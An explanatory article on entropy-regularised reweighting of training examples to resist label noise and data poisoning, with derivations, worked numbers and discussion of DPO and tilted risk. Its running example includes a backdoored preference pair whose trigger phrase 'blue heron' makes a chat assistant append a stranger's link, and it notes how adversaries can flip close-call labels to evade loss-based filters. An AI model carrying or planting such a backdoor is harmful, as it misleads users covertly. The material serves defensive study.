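# Entropy-regularised downweighting of suspect training examples against label noise and data poisoning

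## What are mislabelled and poisoned examples, and what does it mean to weight them?

Entropy-regularised downweighting is a way of training a machine-learning model on data that may contain bad examples. Some bad examples are label noise, meaning that their labels are wrong by accident, either at random or through a systematic error. Others come from data poisoning, in which someone deliberately inserts or alters examples to change what the model learns. The method gives every training example a non-negative weight that scales how much the example counts, instead of deleting suspect ones. An example's weight falls smoothly as its loss rises, where loss measures how badly the model fits the example. An entropy term keeps the weight from concentrating on a few examples.

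Suppose a chat assistant is trained on ten preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Seven are ordinary. In the eighth, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a tired annotator clicked on "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The ninth is a variant of the Monty Hall problem, the game-show puzzle about switching doors, in which the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal no prize. Switching brings no advantage in this variant, and the label correctly favours the response that explains why. The tenth prompt is about resetting a router and ends with the odd phrase "blue heron". Its label favours a response that ends with a link to a stranger's website. Somebody planted this pair as a backdoor, hoping the trained model will add the link whenever the phrase appears and behave normally otherwise.

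A learner that sees only the ten records has none of this information, just the text, the labels, and whatever a model fitted to them can compute. If the ordinary pairs train the model to favour accurate answers, its predictions will lean towards Canberra and disagree with the eighth label, which is wrong. They may disagree just as strongly with the ninth label, which is right, because the puzzle reads like the famous version, in which switching doubles the chance of winning. A single record like the router pair, with its strange phrase, might fit badly, but if an attacker plants twenty of them, the model can learn the pattern, and then all twenty fit well. Telling these cases apart takes something from outside the records, such as a second annotator, knowledge of who supplied each record, or an assumption about what bad examples look like.

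### Loss, risk and weights

Write z_i for the i-th training example, θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; z_i) for the loss. The risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution it is meant for. Nobody knows that distribution, so the usual practice is to minimise the empirical risk, an average over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; z_i)

Each example has weight 1/n here, whatever its quality. The weighted version replaces 1/n with a weight of the example's own:

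Σ w_i ℓ(θ; z_i), with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread across examples. Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019) point out in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* that equal weights are the special case with the highest entropy. Their method uses entropic weights, proportional to exp(−loss/temperature), where the temperature is a constant that sets how sharply weight falls as loss rises.

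### Preference pairs and demonstrations

For preference pairs the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns hidden scores into probabilities of choice. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y). Then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)). Only the difference in reward counts. If the better response leads by 1, annotators who follow the model choose it 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. A label that goes against the better response is therefore not necessarily a mistake: an honest minority choice leaves exactly the same record as a slip of the mouse.

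Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a fixed reference model. At the optimum, the reward of a response equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the model and π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is the margin:

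m = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

with y_w for the response labelled as preferred and y_l for the other. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m).

The margin m is positive when the model favours the labelled preference more than the reference does, and negative when it favours it less. Flipping the label changes the sign of m, so a pair with margin 2 and loss 0.13 becomes a pair with margin −2 and loss 2.13. Training normally begins with the model equal to the reference, so every margin is zero and every loss is log 2, about 0.69. The initial losses therefore give no information about which labels are wrong, and any information in later losses comes from training on the suspect data.

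Plain DPO already weights its examples, in a sense, but it gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts, which is the opposite of downweighting suspect examples. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the gradient by σ(−m), where m is the margin, so the weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Rafailov and colleagues had good reason to want this factor, since a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate. The factor helps correct the model's mistakes when the labels are right, but it does harm when a label is wrong.

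Suppose that after some training the seven ordinary pairs have margin 2, the Australia and Monty Hall pairs have margin −2, and the half-learned router pair has margin 1. The average loss is 0.55, and the two pairs with negative margins contribute 78% of it. If those two get a quarter of the weight of the others, the weighted loss drops to 0.27 and their share of it to 47%. This reduces the damage from the Sydney label, but the model also learns less from the Monty Hall puzzle. The weight of the planted router pair rises from 0.100 to 0.118 because the weights must still sum to one.

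Fine-tuning on demonstrations dispenses with the second response. The data are prompts, each with one response to imitate, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of that response:

−log π(y|x) = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where the sum runs over tokens, the word pieces that the model reads and writes. Rafailov and colleagues use the same objective on the preferred responses to make a reference model where none exists. There is no label to flip. A bad demonstration is simply a response that the model should not imitate, and a high loss may mean that it is false or merely that it is long, since every token adds its own term.

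### Two models of contamination

Statisticians state what can go wrong with a dataset in the form of a contamination model. The classic one, named after the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, is a mixture. Each example comes from

P = (1 − ε) P_0 + ε Q

where P_0 is the clean distribution, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the contamination rate. Roughly εn of the n examples are bad. Osama and colleagues give a range of 1–10% for routine datasets, and more for data that people collect in a hurry. Preference data can be worse. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports of more than 25% inconsistent feedback in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. (Inconsistent is weaker than wrong. Under Bradley-Terry, honest annotators produce some inconsistency too.) They model label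 flips as a Huber mixture in which Q supplies pairs with the two responses swapped.

The strong contamination model starts with a sample of n clean examples. An adversary then inspects them and replaces up to εn with anything it likes. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that, unlike Huber's adversary, this one sees the sample before acting and can remove examples as well as add them. Huber's model can also describe deliberate attacks, since Q can be as malicious as one likes. In the set of ten, a Huber adversary could add the router pair. A strong adversary could also choose which clean pair it replaces, such as the only other one about home networking, whose label taught the model to leave links out.

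In some models, the adversary can change only the labels. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) includes an adversary who can change a fraction of the labels but not the inputs. This fits an annotator who labels prompts written by someone else. For regression, *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) also distinguishes whether the corruption of the response may depend on the input. Random misclicks don't depend on the input, but errors do when an annotator always prefers the longer answer or an attacker flips only the pairs about one company.

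Seeing the sample helps an adversary less, in principle, than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant proved that if a procedure withstands an oblivious adversary, who must commit before the sample exists, then running it on a random part of a larger sample withstands the corresponding adaptive adversary. However, their bound on the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so a thousand examples become something like a trillion, too many to annotate in practice. Some increase is unavoidable, because estimating how many values a uniform distribution covers takes roughly the square of the original sample size once the adversary can look before deleting points. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) also showed that learning despite an adversary who adds points after looking is a strictly harder requirement than learning despite one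 who adds them blind. This is compatible with Blanc and Valiant's result because their bound also grows with the number of changes open to the adversary, which can be infinite.

The assumptions that are safe for loss-based weights depend on the choice of model. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that flipped pairs have a likelihood close to zero under the true model. Careless flips of clear-cut pairs can meet that condition, but someone who has read the dataset can instead flip close calls, whose likelihood is not close to zero.

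Under either model, more data does not solve the problem. Suppose that up to one label in ten may come from Q, and that 52% of the labels on some type of prompt favour the shorter response. The share among clean labels could then be anything from 47% to 58%, depending on whether the bad labels all favour the shorter response or all favour the longer one. A million more labels would make the 52% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range, so we still would not know which response most clean labels favour. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the same argument for the mean of a Gaussian. Two clean distributions with means a distance of order ε apart can produce identical mixtures, given suitable noise. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" in practice for this reason. That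 criticism seems fair when the errors come from scattered carelessness, but less so when somebody profits from them.

### Fitting, finding and preventing

People dealing with bad data may want a model that fits the clean distribution, a list of the bad examples, or a model without one particular planted behaviour. Success at one goal is weak evidence of success at another.

A model can fit well without identifying the bad examples. The median of a one-dimensional Gaussian sample, for example, stays within a distance of order 1/√n + ε of the true mean even under strong contamination, as Kamath explains, whereas changing a single value can move the sample mean arbitrarily far.

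Finding bad examples is often harder than limiting their influence. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, treat robust estimation and outlier detection as separate problems, and explain why detection is difficult when each example has many coordinates. A bad example may be no larger than a good one and no farther from its neighbours, yet a few per cent of such examples shift the average if they all deviate slightly in the same direction. A list of suspects has uses that a robust fit lacks, and Fujisawa and colleagues mention evaluating annotators and cleaning datasets. But a wrong entry on the list can do more harm than a wrong weight. Giving the Monty Hall pair too little weight loses a little training signal, while listing it as suspect is unjust to the annotator if the list decides their pay.

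Preventing a planted behaviour means controlling what the model does on a tiny fraction of inputs, which barely affect average loss. If "blue heron" occurs in one real prompt in a million, a model that adds the link every time the phrase appears has almost the same average loss as one that never does, and still counts as a good fit. A filter that catches 95% of the planted pairs has failed if the remaining 5% are enough to teach the model the rule. Whether planted examples have unusual losses at all has to be tested by experiment.

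### From Tukey to reweighted fitting

The idea of weighting suspect observations predates large-scale machine learning. Riani and Hubert (2021), in an editorial for a special issue on "Advances in Robust Statistics", trace an early use of the word "robustness" to George Box and the modern subject to John Tukey's work of 1960 and Huber's of 1964. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey's decisive step was to see that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to seemingly negligible departures from their assumptions. Tukey wanted to achieve robustness "by weighting or trimming the observations", whereas Box thought that statisticians should leave the data alone and make the model itself robust. Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992), supplied a theory for contaminated normal distributions, with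 estimators that lie between the mean and the median.

Frank Hampel added two measures of how contamination affects an estimate. Influence is how far a small amount of contamination at a given point moves the fitted model. The breakdown point is the smallest share of contamination that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) noted that this share is zero for ordinary least squares, and proposed minimising the median of the squared errors instead of their sum. Trimmed estimators drop a fixed number of extreme values. Tukey thought this too drastic and suggested replacing them with the nearest remaining value, which he called Winsorizing, though trimming later turned out to do what Winsorizing was supposed to do. Tukey and Hampel also designed redescending estimators, in which an observation's influence returns to zero as it becomes more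 extreme. For decades, most of this work did not extend to high dimensions. Kamath reports that until 2016, every method for estimating a mean either took time exponential in the number of dimensions or had an error that grew with that number.

Iteratively reweighted least squares, which *Robust Nonlinear Regression Using the Dogleg Algorithm* credits to 1974 papers by Beaton and Tukey and by Andrews, made soft weights a routine tool. The analyst fits a line, scales the residuals (the gaps between the data and the line), converts them into weights, refits with those weights, and repeats until little changes. *A System of Subroutines For Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Computations*, by Coleman, Holland and colleagues, let the user choose among eight functions for converting residuals into weights. The algorithm of Osama and colleagues also alternates between fitting and reweighting,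 starting from equal weights, but it can use any loss in place of the residual. The user chooses only an upper limit on the contamination rate, and a constraint on entropy determines the shape of the weight function.

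## How does an entropy penalty turn losses into example weights?

A learner that reweights its examples chooses two things at once, the model and the weights. The simplest way to state this choice is to minimise the weighted loss over both:

minimise Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ) over θ and w, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

where ℓ_i(θ) is short for ℓ(θ; z_i). This fails because the sum is linear in the weights. For any fixed model, moving weight from an example with a higher loss to one with a lower loss reduces the sum, so the minimum puts all the weight on the example that the model fits best. The model then has only that one example to fit. If the model is a straight line, every line through any single data point reaches a loss of zero, and the objective has no preference among them. In the set of ten preference pairs, a model could do very well by fitting the planted router pair and ignoring the other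 nine.

*Cheap robust learning of data anomalies with analytically-solvable entropic outlier sparsification* (Horenko, 2021) describes the joint problem as ill-posed. Statisticians commonly fix this with a parametric assumption, such as a cut-off based on how far normally distributed points usually stray. Horenko instead adds an entropy term, which needs no assumption about the shape of the data.

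### Deriving the weights

The entropy of the weights is H(w) = −Σ w_i log w_i, with natural logarithms. It is zero when one example has all the weight and log n when all n examples have equal weight. The penalised objective is

F(w) = Σ w_i ℓ_i − a H(w) = Σ w_i ℓ_i + a Σ w_i log w_i

where a > 0 is the temperature. Hold the model fixed for now, so that the losses are just n numbers. To enforce the condition that the weights sum to one, attach it with a Lagrange multiplier ν:

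L(w, ν) = Σ w_i ℓ_i + a Σ w_i log w_i + ν (Σ w_i − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

ℓ_i + a (log w_i + 1) + ν = 0

Solving for the weight gives

w_i = exp(−1 − ν/a) · exp(−ℓ_i/a)

The first factor is the same for every example, and its value follows from the requirement that the weights sum to one. So

w_i = exp(−ℓ_i/a) / Z, with Z = Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j/a)

The condition w_i ≥ 0 takes care of itself because exponentials are positive. It remains to check that this point is a minimum and that there is no other. Call the solution w*. Inserting its formula into the objective shows that, for any weights w,

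F(w) = a KL(w‖w*) − a log Z

where KL(w‖w*) = Σ w_i log(w_i/w*_i) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when w = w* and positive otherwise. The second term does not contain w at all, so w* is the unique minimum and the lowest value of F is −a log Z.

The weights depend only on differences in loss, so adding the same constant to every loss leaves them unchanged. The ratio of example i's weight to example j's is exp(−(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)/a), where a is the temperature, so raising one example's loss by a divides its weight relative to the others by e, about 2.72. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, an example's weight is proportional to the model's probability for the observed label, raised to the power 1/a. At a = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability itself.

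In the set of ten preference pairs, the Australia and Monty Hall pairs each had a loss 2 higher than the ordinary pairs. A temperature of 1.44 gives them a quarter of the ordinary weight, since exp(−2/1.44) is 0.25.

### Five losses at three temperatures

Suppose a model has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0 on five examples, and only the last example is mislabelled. The effective sample size in the last column is exp(H(w)), where H(w) is the entropy of the weights. It equals n, the number of examples, when the weights are equal.

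| Temperature | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 3.0 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (equal weights) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.284 | 0.257 | 0.232 | 0.210 | 0.017 | 4.24 |
| 0.61 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.003 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.0000004 | 3.47 |

With equal weights, the bad example accounts for 68% of the total loss. At temperature 1, its share falls to 13%, and the four clean examples still have similar weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 removes the bad example's remaining influence, but most of the change is among the clean examples. The one with loss 0.5 drops to half the weight it would have under equal weighting, while the best-fitted example gets almost half of the total weight. A low temperature therefore has a drawback even when the bad example is easy to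 spot, because the formula that suppresses a loss of 3.0 also favours clean examples with lower losses over other clean examples.

### Choosing the temperature

Horenko's method, entropic outlier sparsification, keeps the temperature fixed at a value the user chooses while the model and weights change. A sensible value depends on the scale of the loss. If the loss of a demonstration is a sum over tokens, switching to an average divides each loss by the length of its response, and the same temperature then gives different weights. In experiments with Gaussian data, Horenko divided the log-likelihood by the number of dimensions, which also affects what temperature is suitable.

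Robust risk minimisation, the method of Osama and colleagues, derives the temperature from an upper limit on the contamination rate, written here as ε_max. If the limit is right, roughly (1 − ε_max)n or more of the examples are clean. Equal weights on exactly (1 − ε_max)n examples, and zero on the rest, have entropy log[(1 − ε_max)n]. The method therefore minimises the weighted loss over weights whose entropy is at least this high:

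minimise Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ), subject to H(w) ≥ log[(1 − ε_max)n]

This version sets a floor on the entropy instead of penalising it. The Lagrangian attaches a multiplier λ to the floor, which adds λ(log[(1 − ε_max)n] − H(w)) to the weighted loss. Apart from a constant, this is Horenko's penalty with λ in place of a. The solution has the same exponential form, but the temperature is now an unknown that the floor determines.

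To see how, consider what happens to the entropy as the temperature rises. Its derivative is

dH/da = Var_w(ℓ)/a³

where Var_w(ℓ) is the variance of the losses under the current weights. Unless all the losses are equal, the entropy increases steadily with temperature, so it equals the floor at exactly one temperature. In the five-loss example, a limit of 20% gives a floor of log 4, and the matching temperature is about 0.61, as in the third row of the table. When the limit approaches zero, the floor approaches log n and the temperature goes to infinity, which brings back equal weights.

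Osama and colleagues say that the floor ensures an effective sample size of (1 − ε_max)n. That is true by definition if effective sample size means exp(H), but it doesn't mean that the model learns from that many clean examples, because the floor limits how concentrated the weight is and doesn't control which examples get it. An effective sample size of 4 also gives slightly less precision than four equally weighted observations. For fixed weights, the variance of a weighted average of independent observations is proportional to Σ w_i², so an average using the weights in the third row is as precise as one using 3.9 equally weighted observations.

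Deleting the bad example and weighting the other four equally would also meet the entropy floor of log 4, with a weighted loss of 0.350. The entropic weights reach a lower loss of 0.338 by leaving a weight of 0.003 on the bad example and weighting the clean examples less evenly, in favour of those the model fits best.

Minimisation under the floor also downweights examples when the data are clean. If the loss of 3.0 is replaced with 0.6, the five losses are evenly spaced and none looks suspect. A fixed temperature of 0.61 would downweight the last example only mildly, to 0.14. But minimisation under the floor still reduces the effective sample size to 4. This requires a temperature of 0.20, which gives the best-fitted example 0.43 of the weight and the last one 0.06. A generous limit makes this worse. With the original five losses and a limit of 40%, the temperature is 0.13, one clean example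 gets 0.56 of the weight and the clean example with loss 0.5 gets 0.06. The floor is slack only when at least (1 − ε_max)n examples tie for the lowest loss, and those examples then share all the weight equally.

In exchange, the floor makes the method independent of the units of the loss. If every loss becomes ten times larger, the matching temperature does too, and the weights stay the same. A contamination limit is also easier than a temperature to discuss with whoever collected the data. However, setting the limit at 40% as a precaution also strongly affects how the clean examples are weighted.

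### Other penalties and other starting weights

The weights are exponential in the loss because the penalty uses entropy. *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Kumar and Amid, 2021) limits how far the weights may move from equal weights, using several divergences. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights, which is log n − H(w), gives the same entropic weights. The paper tunes the temperature directly rather than the corresponding limit on the divergence. Swapping the two distributions in this divergence gives weights proportional to 1/(ℓ_i + μ), where μ is a tuning constant. The Pearson chi-squared divergence gives weights proportional to μ − ℓ_i, or zero where that is negative.

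All three penalties can be tuned to treat the four clean examples almost identically. Entropy at temperature 1 gives them weights from 0.28 to 0.21, the reverse divergence with μ = 0.5 gives 0.28 to 0.20, and the chi-squared version with μ = 1.5 gives 0.28 to 0.22. The bad example gets 0.017, 0.056 and exactly zero, respectively. The choice of penalty therefore mainly affects how quickly weight disappears in the tail, where the suspect examples are.

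The penalty can also be on divergence from unequal starting weights. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) show that if the starting weights are w⁰_i, the solution is proportional to w⁰_i exp(−score_i/a). A developer who trusts one annotator twice as much as another could give the first annotator's examples twice the starting weight, and the losses would then adjust the weights. The derivation doesn't require the score to be a loss, and Jo and colleagues use a different score.

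### Fitting the model and the weights in turn

So far the model has been fixed. To choose it together with the weights, both methods alternate:

1. Start with some weights. Osama and colleagues use equal ones, and Horenko uses random ones.
2. Fit the model by minimising the weighted loss with these weights.
3. Compute every example's loss under the new model, and insert the losses into the formula for the weights.
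4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective hardly changes.

The second step is an ordinary weighted fit, so existing software can do it. The third takes little computation. Horenko notes that, once the losses are available, its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples and does not depend on how many coordinates each one has. For a large language model, computing those losses and refitting the model will take far more computation than the exponentials. The entropy floor adds a search for the temperature. *Robust Localization in Wireless Networks From Corrupted Signals* (Osama, Zachariah and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on locating a radio receiver from the timing of signals, solves this step with a barrier method, a general technique for constrained problems. Repeatedly halving an interval is enough, though, because the entropy always rises with temperature.

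Neither step can raise the objective, because step 2 finds the best model for the current weights and step 3 finds the best weights for the current model. If the losses have a lower bound, the objective's values must therefore converge. Osama and colleagues cite a stronger result, that the algorithm converges to a critical point when the set of allowed parameters is closed and convex. At a critical point, no small change in the model or the weights lowers the objective to first order.

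However, a single bad example can make the algorithm stop at a critical point far from the best solution. Suppose we fit a line y = θx by least squares to nine good observations at x = 1, y = 1 and one bad observation at x = 10, y = −10. The good observations alone give a slope of 1, but the bad one is so far out that the first fit, with equal weights, has a slope of −0.83. The squared error of that line is 3.37 on each good observation and 2.73 on the bad one, so reweighting increases the weight of the bad one. With a contamination limit of 10%, which is exactly right here, that weight rises from 0.10 to 0.26 and the slope moves to −0.945. The good observations still have the higher loss, so the weights don't change again and the algorithm stops.

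The weighted loss at this point is 2.87. A slope of 1 with equal weights on the nine good observations satisfies the same floor and has a loss of zero, so the right answer has the lower objective, but the algorithm never reaches it from equal weights. If the bad observation had started with a weight below 1/11 instead of 1/10, the first fit would have had a lower loss on the good observations, and the next step would have put all the weight on them. Running several random starts and keeping the result with the lowest objective can help. In general, the weights are only as good as the first model that produces the losses, and an example may have a low loss because it has already shaped that model.

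Refitting a large neural network to convergence in every round takes too much computation, so Kumar and Amid compute weights within each minibatch, the small group of examples used for one training step, and then take a single gradient step. This avoids storing weights for the whole dataset, but it makes an example's weight depend on the others in its batch. At temperature 1, an example with a loss of 3.0 gets a weight of 0.017 next to the four clean examples, but if five such examples land in the same batch, each gets 0.2 and the batch has the same total weight as any other. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping a running estimate of the normaliser across batches. If the normaliser came from the set containing the four clean examples, each of the five bad examples would count for 0.086 of an average example.

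### The loss that the weights minimise

The weights can be eliminated from the problem altogether. For any model, the lowest value of the penalised objective is −a log Z. Adding the constant a log n, which doesn't affect the choice of model, gives a function of the model alone:

R(θ) = −a log[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓ_i(θ)/a)]

Now write t = −1/a:

R(θ) = (1/t) log[(1/n) Σ exp(t ℓ_i(θ))]

Li and colleagues call this the tilted empirical risk, with tilt t. Horenko's method with temperature a therefore minimises the tilted risk with t = −1/a, although the two papers reach it in different ways. For the five losses, the tilted risk at infinite temperature is their plain average, 0.88. It drops to 0.55 at temperature 1 and 0.36 at temperature 0.2, and approaches the lowest loss, 0.2, as the temperature goes to zero. Minimising the risk in that limit is the ill-posed problem that the derivation started from.

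With a positive tilt, the same algebra yields a maximum over weights instead of a minimum, so the examples with the highest losses count most. Kumar and Amid draw the same contrast with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst reweighting of the data. People use that approach when they regard badly fitted examples as neglected rather than wrong. The choice of sign therefore depends on what one believes high losses mean, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

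The gradient of the tilted risk is simple:

∇R(θ) = Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)

where w_i are the entropic weights at the current model. The weights depend on θ too, but this dependence adds no term of its own. They already minimise the penalised objective, so a tiny change in them has no first-order effect. In practice, one computes the weights, freezes them, and differentiates only the losses.

It is easy to go wrong here, and one equation in the robust risk minimisation paper invites the mistake. Osama and colleagues insert the optimal weights into the weighted loss, leave out the normaliser, and arrive at what they call an equivalent problem:

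minimise Σ exp(−ℓ_i(θ)/λ*) ℓ_i(θ)

with λ* as the temperature. If one treats λ* as a constant, this is not equivalent at all. The expression ℓ exp(−ℓ/λ*) rises until the loss reaches λ* and then falls back towards zero, so a model can reduce the sum by fitting the examples worse. At a temperature of 0.6, the five losses give a total of 0.77. If the model got so bad that all five losses were 6, the total would be about 0.001.

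The equation is correct only if one divides by the normaliser and recomputes both it and the temperature for every candidate model, since both depend on the losses. Restoring the normaliser is not enough if the temperature stays fixed. Differentiating the weighted loss, including the weights, then multiplies each example's gradient by

w_i [1 − (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/a]

where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. For the example with loss 3.0 this factor is negative at a temperature of 0.6, so a training step would push its loss even higher. When the temperature also moves with the model so as to keep the entropy at the floor, the extra term cancels exactly and the factor is w_i again. The algorithm that Osama and colleagues actually run keeps the weights frozen while it fits the model, so the equation does not affect their results. It would affect someone who implemented the equation directly with automatic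 differentiation.

### Local minima and guarantees

Eliminating the weights also shows why the alternating algorithm can get stuck. The tilted risk with negative tilt is a minimum over several convex functions, and such a minimum is generally not convex. Li and colleagues give its second derivative as a weighted average of the losses' second derivatives, plus t times a term that measures how much the examples' gradients differ. When t is negative, these differences reduce the curvature and can make it negative.

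For example, when we estimate a mean θ with squared error ℓ_i = (x_i − θ)², the entropic weights form a Gaussian bell curve around θ with variance a/2, as Horenko points out. The curvature of the tilted risk is 2 − (4/a) Var_w(x), which is negative wherever the weighted variance of the data exceeds a/2. Two clusters that are far apart compared with the width of the bell can therefore each have a local minimum. At a high enough temperature, the bell covers both clusters and there is only one minimum.

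Li and colleagues suggest starting from zero tilt, the ordinary fit, and gradually making the tilt more negative while following the solution. They report good results on several real problems. The approach relies on the ordinary fit already matching the good observations better than the bad ones. In the line example, the least-squares line fits the bad observation better than the good ones, so making the tilt more negative favours the bad observation even more.

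*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for negative tilt when the losses are unbounded. If the average squared loss on a given distribution is at most κ², the tilted risk at temperature a understates the ordinary risk by at most κ²/a, so halving the temperature doubles the bound. The paper also shows, for a finite set of candidate models, that the tilted risk on n training examples comes within order 1/√n of the true risk. (Weaker assumptions about the losses give slower rates.) To reach that rate, however, the temperature has to grow like √n, so the weights become nearly equal as the dataset grows. This suits data in which correct examples occasionally have large losses. But if a constant 10% of the labels are wrong, the learner has to keep downweighting those examples however large the dataset is, and a temperature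 that grows like √n would restore their weight.

Aminian and colleagues provide separate bounds for that case, which allow outliers to shift the training distribution but still require the losses to have bounded moments. In regression problems, they also use their bounds to choose the tilt from the data.

### What maximum entropy does and does not justify

Horenko describes the maximum-entropy weights as the least biased, which is right in the sense that they are the most even of all the weightings of the five examples with the same weighted loss. The weights depend only on the losses, so two examples with the same loss always get the same weight, regardless of who supplied them or what they are about.

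This argument covers how to spread weight once one has decided to favour low losses, but not why one should favour them. The Australia and Monty Hall pairs get the same weight because their losses were equal.

An entropic weight is also not the probability that an example is clean. Computing that probability requires a model of how examples go bad. Suppose that labels have two possible values, that someone flips 20% of them at random, and that the fitted model's probabilities for the true labels are correct. By Bayes' rule, a label with loss 0.2 is then unflipped with probability 0.95, a label with loss 0.5 with probability 0.86, and a label with loss 3.0 with probability 0.17. At temperature 1, the second example gets 74% of the first one's weight, although both are probably fine, and the third gets 6%, although about one in six such labels is correct. Non-random flips would change these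 probabilities but not the weights.

The same caution applies to using weights to list suspects, because the loss at which a fixed cut-off flags an example depends on the temperature. In the paper on radio signals, Osama and colleagues flag any observation whose weight is below 0.00001. With their 100 observations, that is a thousandth of an equal share, and a weight falls that low when the observation's loss exceeds that of one with an equal share by about seven times the temperature. In the five-loss example, this cut-off would miss the bad label at a temperature of 0.61 and catch it at 0.2, although the loss is 3.0 in both cases.

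Jo and colleagues keep the exponential formula, which is the same as Horenko's when the starting weights are equal. They replace the loss with a different score, because a high loss may come from a wrong label or from a rare kind of example that the model has neglected. To compute the scores, they compare the training data with a small, separately collected validation set that has clean labels and known subgroups. An example's score reflects how much harder it would be to turn the training distribution into the validation distribution if the example had more weight.

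## How does soft weighting differ from deleting examples or capping their loss?

Deleting suspect examples and downweighting them are solutions to almost the same problem. Hard trimming keeps a fixed number h of examples at full weight and removes the rest. Like the entropic method, it minimises the weighted loss over the model and the weights together. But it prevents collapse onto a single example by capping each weight, with no entropy term:

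minimise Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ) over θ and w, with 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1/h and Σ w_i = 1

*Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Zheng, Worku and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, apart from a factor of h, to fit curves to health and economic data.

For a fixed model, the solution gives weight 1/h, the most any example can receive, to each of the h examples with the lowest losses and zero to the rest. This is because moving weight to an example with a lower loss reduces the weighted sum of losses. An entropy term prevents this all-or-nothing result because its slope becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so raising a weight slightly above zero always lowers the objective.

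With losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0 and h = 4, trimming gives the first four examples a weight of 0.25 each and the last one a weight of 0. *Robust Learning of Trimmed Estimators via Manifold Sampling* (Menickelly and Wild, 2018) writes the trimming objective without weights, as the mean of the h smallest losses.

The user has to choose h, the amount of data to keep. Analysts often keep 90%, and Zheng and colleagues call choosing h automatically an open problem. In one of their examples, a 2021 upload of World Bank data contained a group of records with high life expectancy and low GDP. Their method, set to remove 3% of the data, excluded this group. The World Bank later corrected the records, but it is rare to get such confirmation that the removed data were wrong.

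### Either side of the cut

Suppose the five losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.49, 0.51 and 3.0, and the learner keeps the three examples with the lowest losses. The example with loss 0.49 gets full weight and the one with loss 0.51 gets none. If the next training step reverses their order, their weights swap. With entropic weights at a temperature of 0.61, the example with loss 0.51 gets 97% as much weight as the one with loss 0.49, and a small change in either loss changes the weights only slightly.

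Trimming does better away from the cut. It gives the examples with losses 0.2 and 0.49 equal weight, whereas the entropic weights give the second only 62% of the first's weight, although both may be good. Trimming also removes the example with loss 3.0 completely. Its drawbacks are that the decision at the cut is arbitrary and that the objective has kinks where two examples swap places across the cut, which complicates optimisation.

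### Weights as a changed loss

If a rule weights each example according to its own loss, training with that rule is the same as training with a different loss. Let w(ℓ) be the factor that multiplies an example's gradient. The changed loss is

L(ℓ) = ∫ w(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = ℓ

because its gradient is w(ℓ)∇ℓ. If the rule is to delete every example whose loss exceeds c, then L(ℓ) = min(ℓ, c). Capping the loss therefore has the same effect on training as deletion: an example above the cap still adds c to the total, but it no longer moves the model. Hard trimming differs only in that its cut moves so as to keep exactly h examples.

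For w(ℓ) = exp(−ℓ/a), the changed loss is

L(ℓ) = a[1 − exp(−ℓ/a)]

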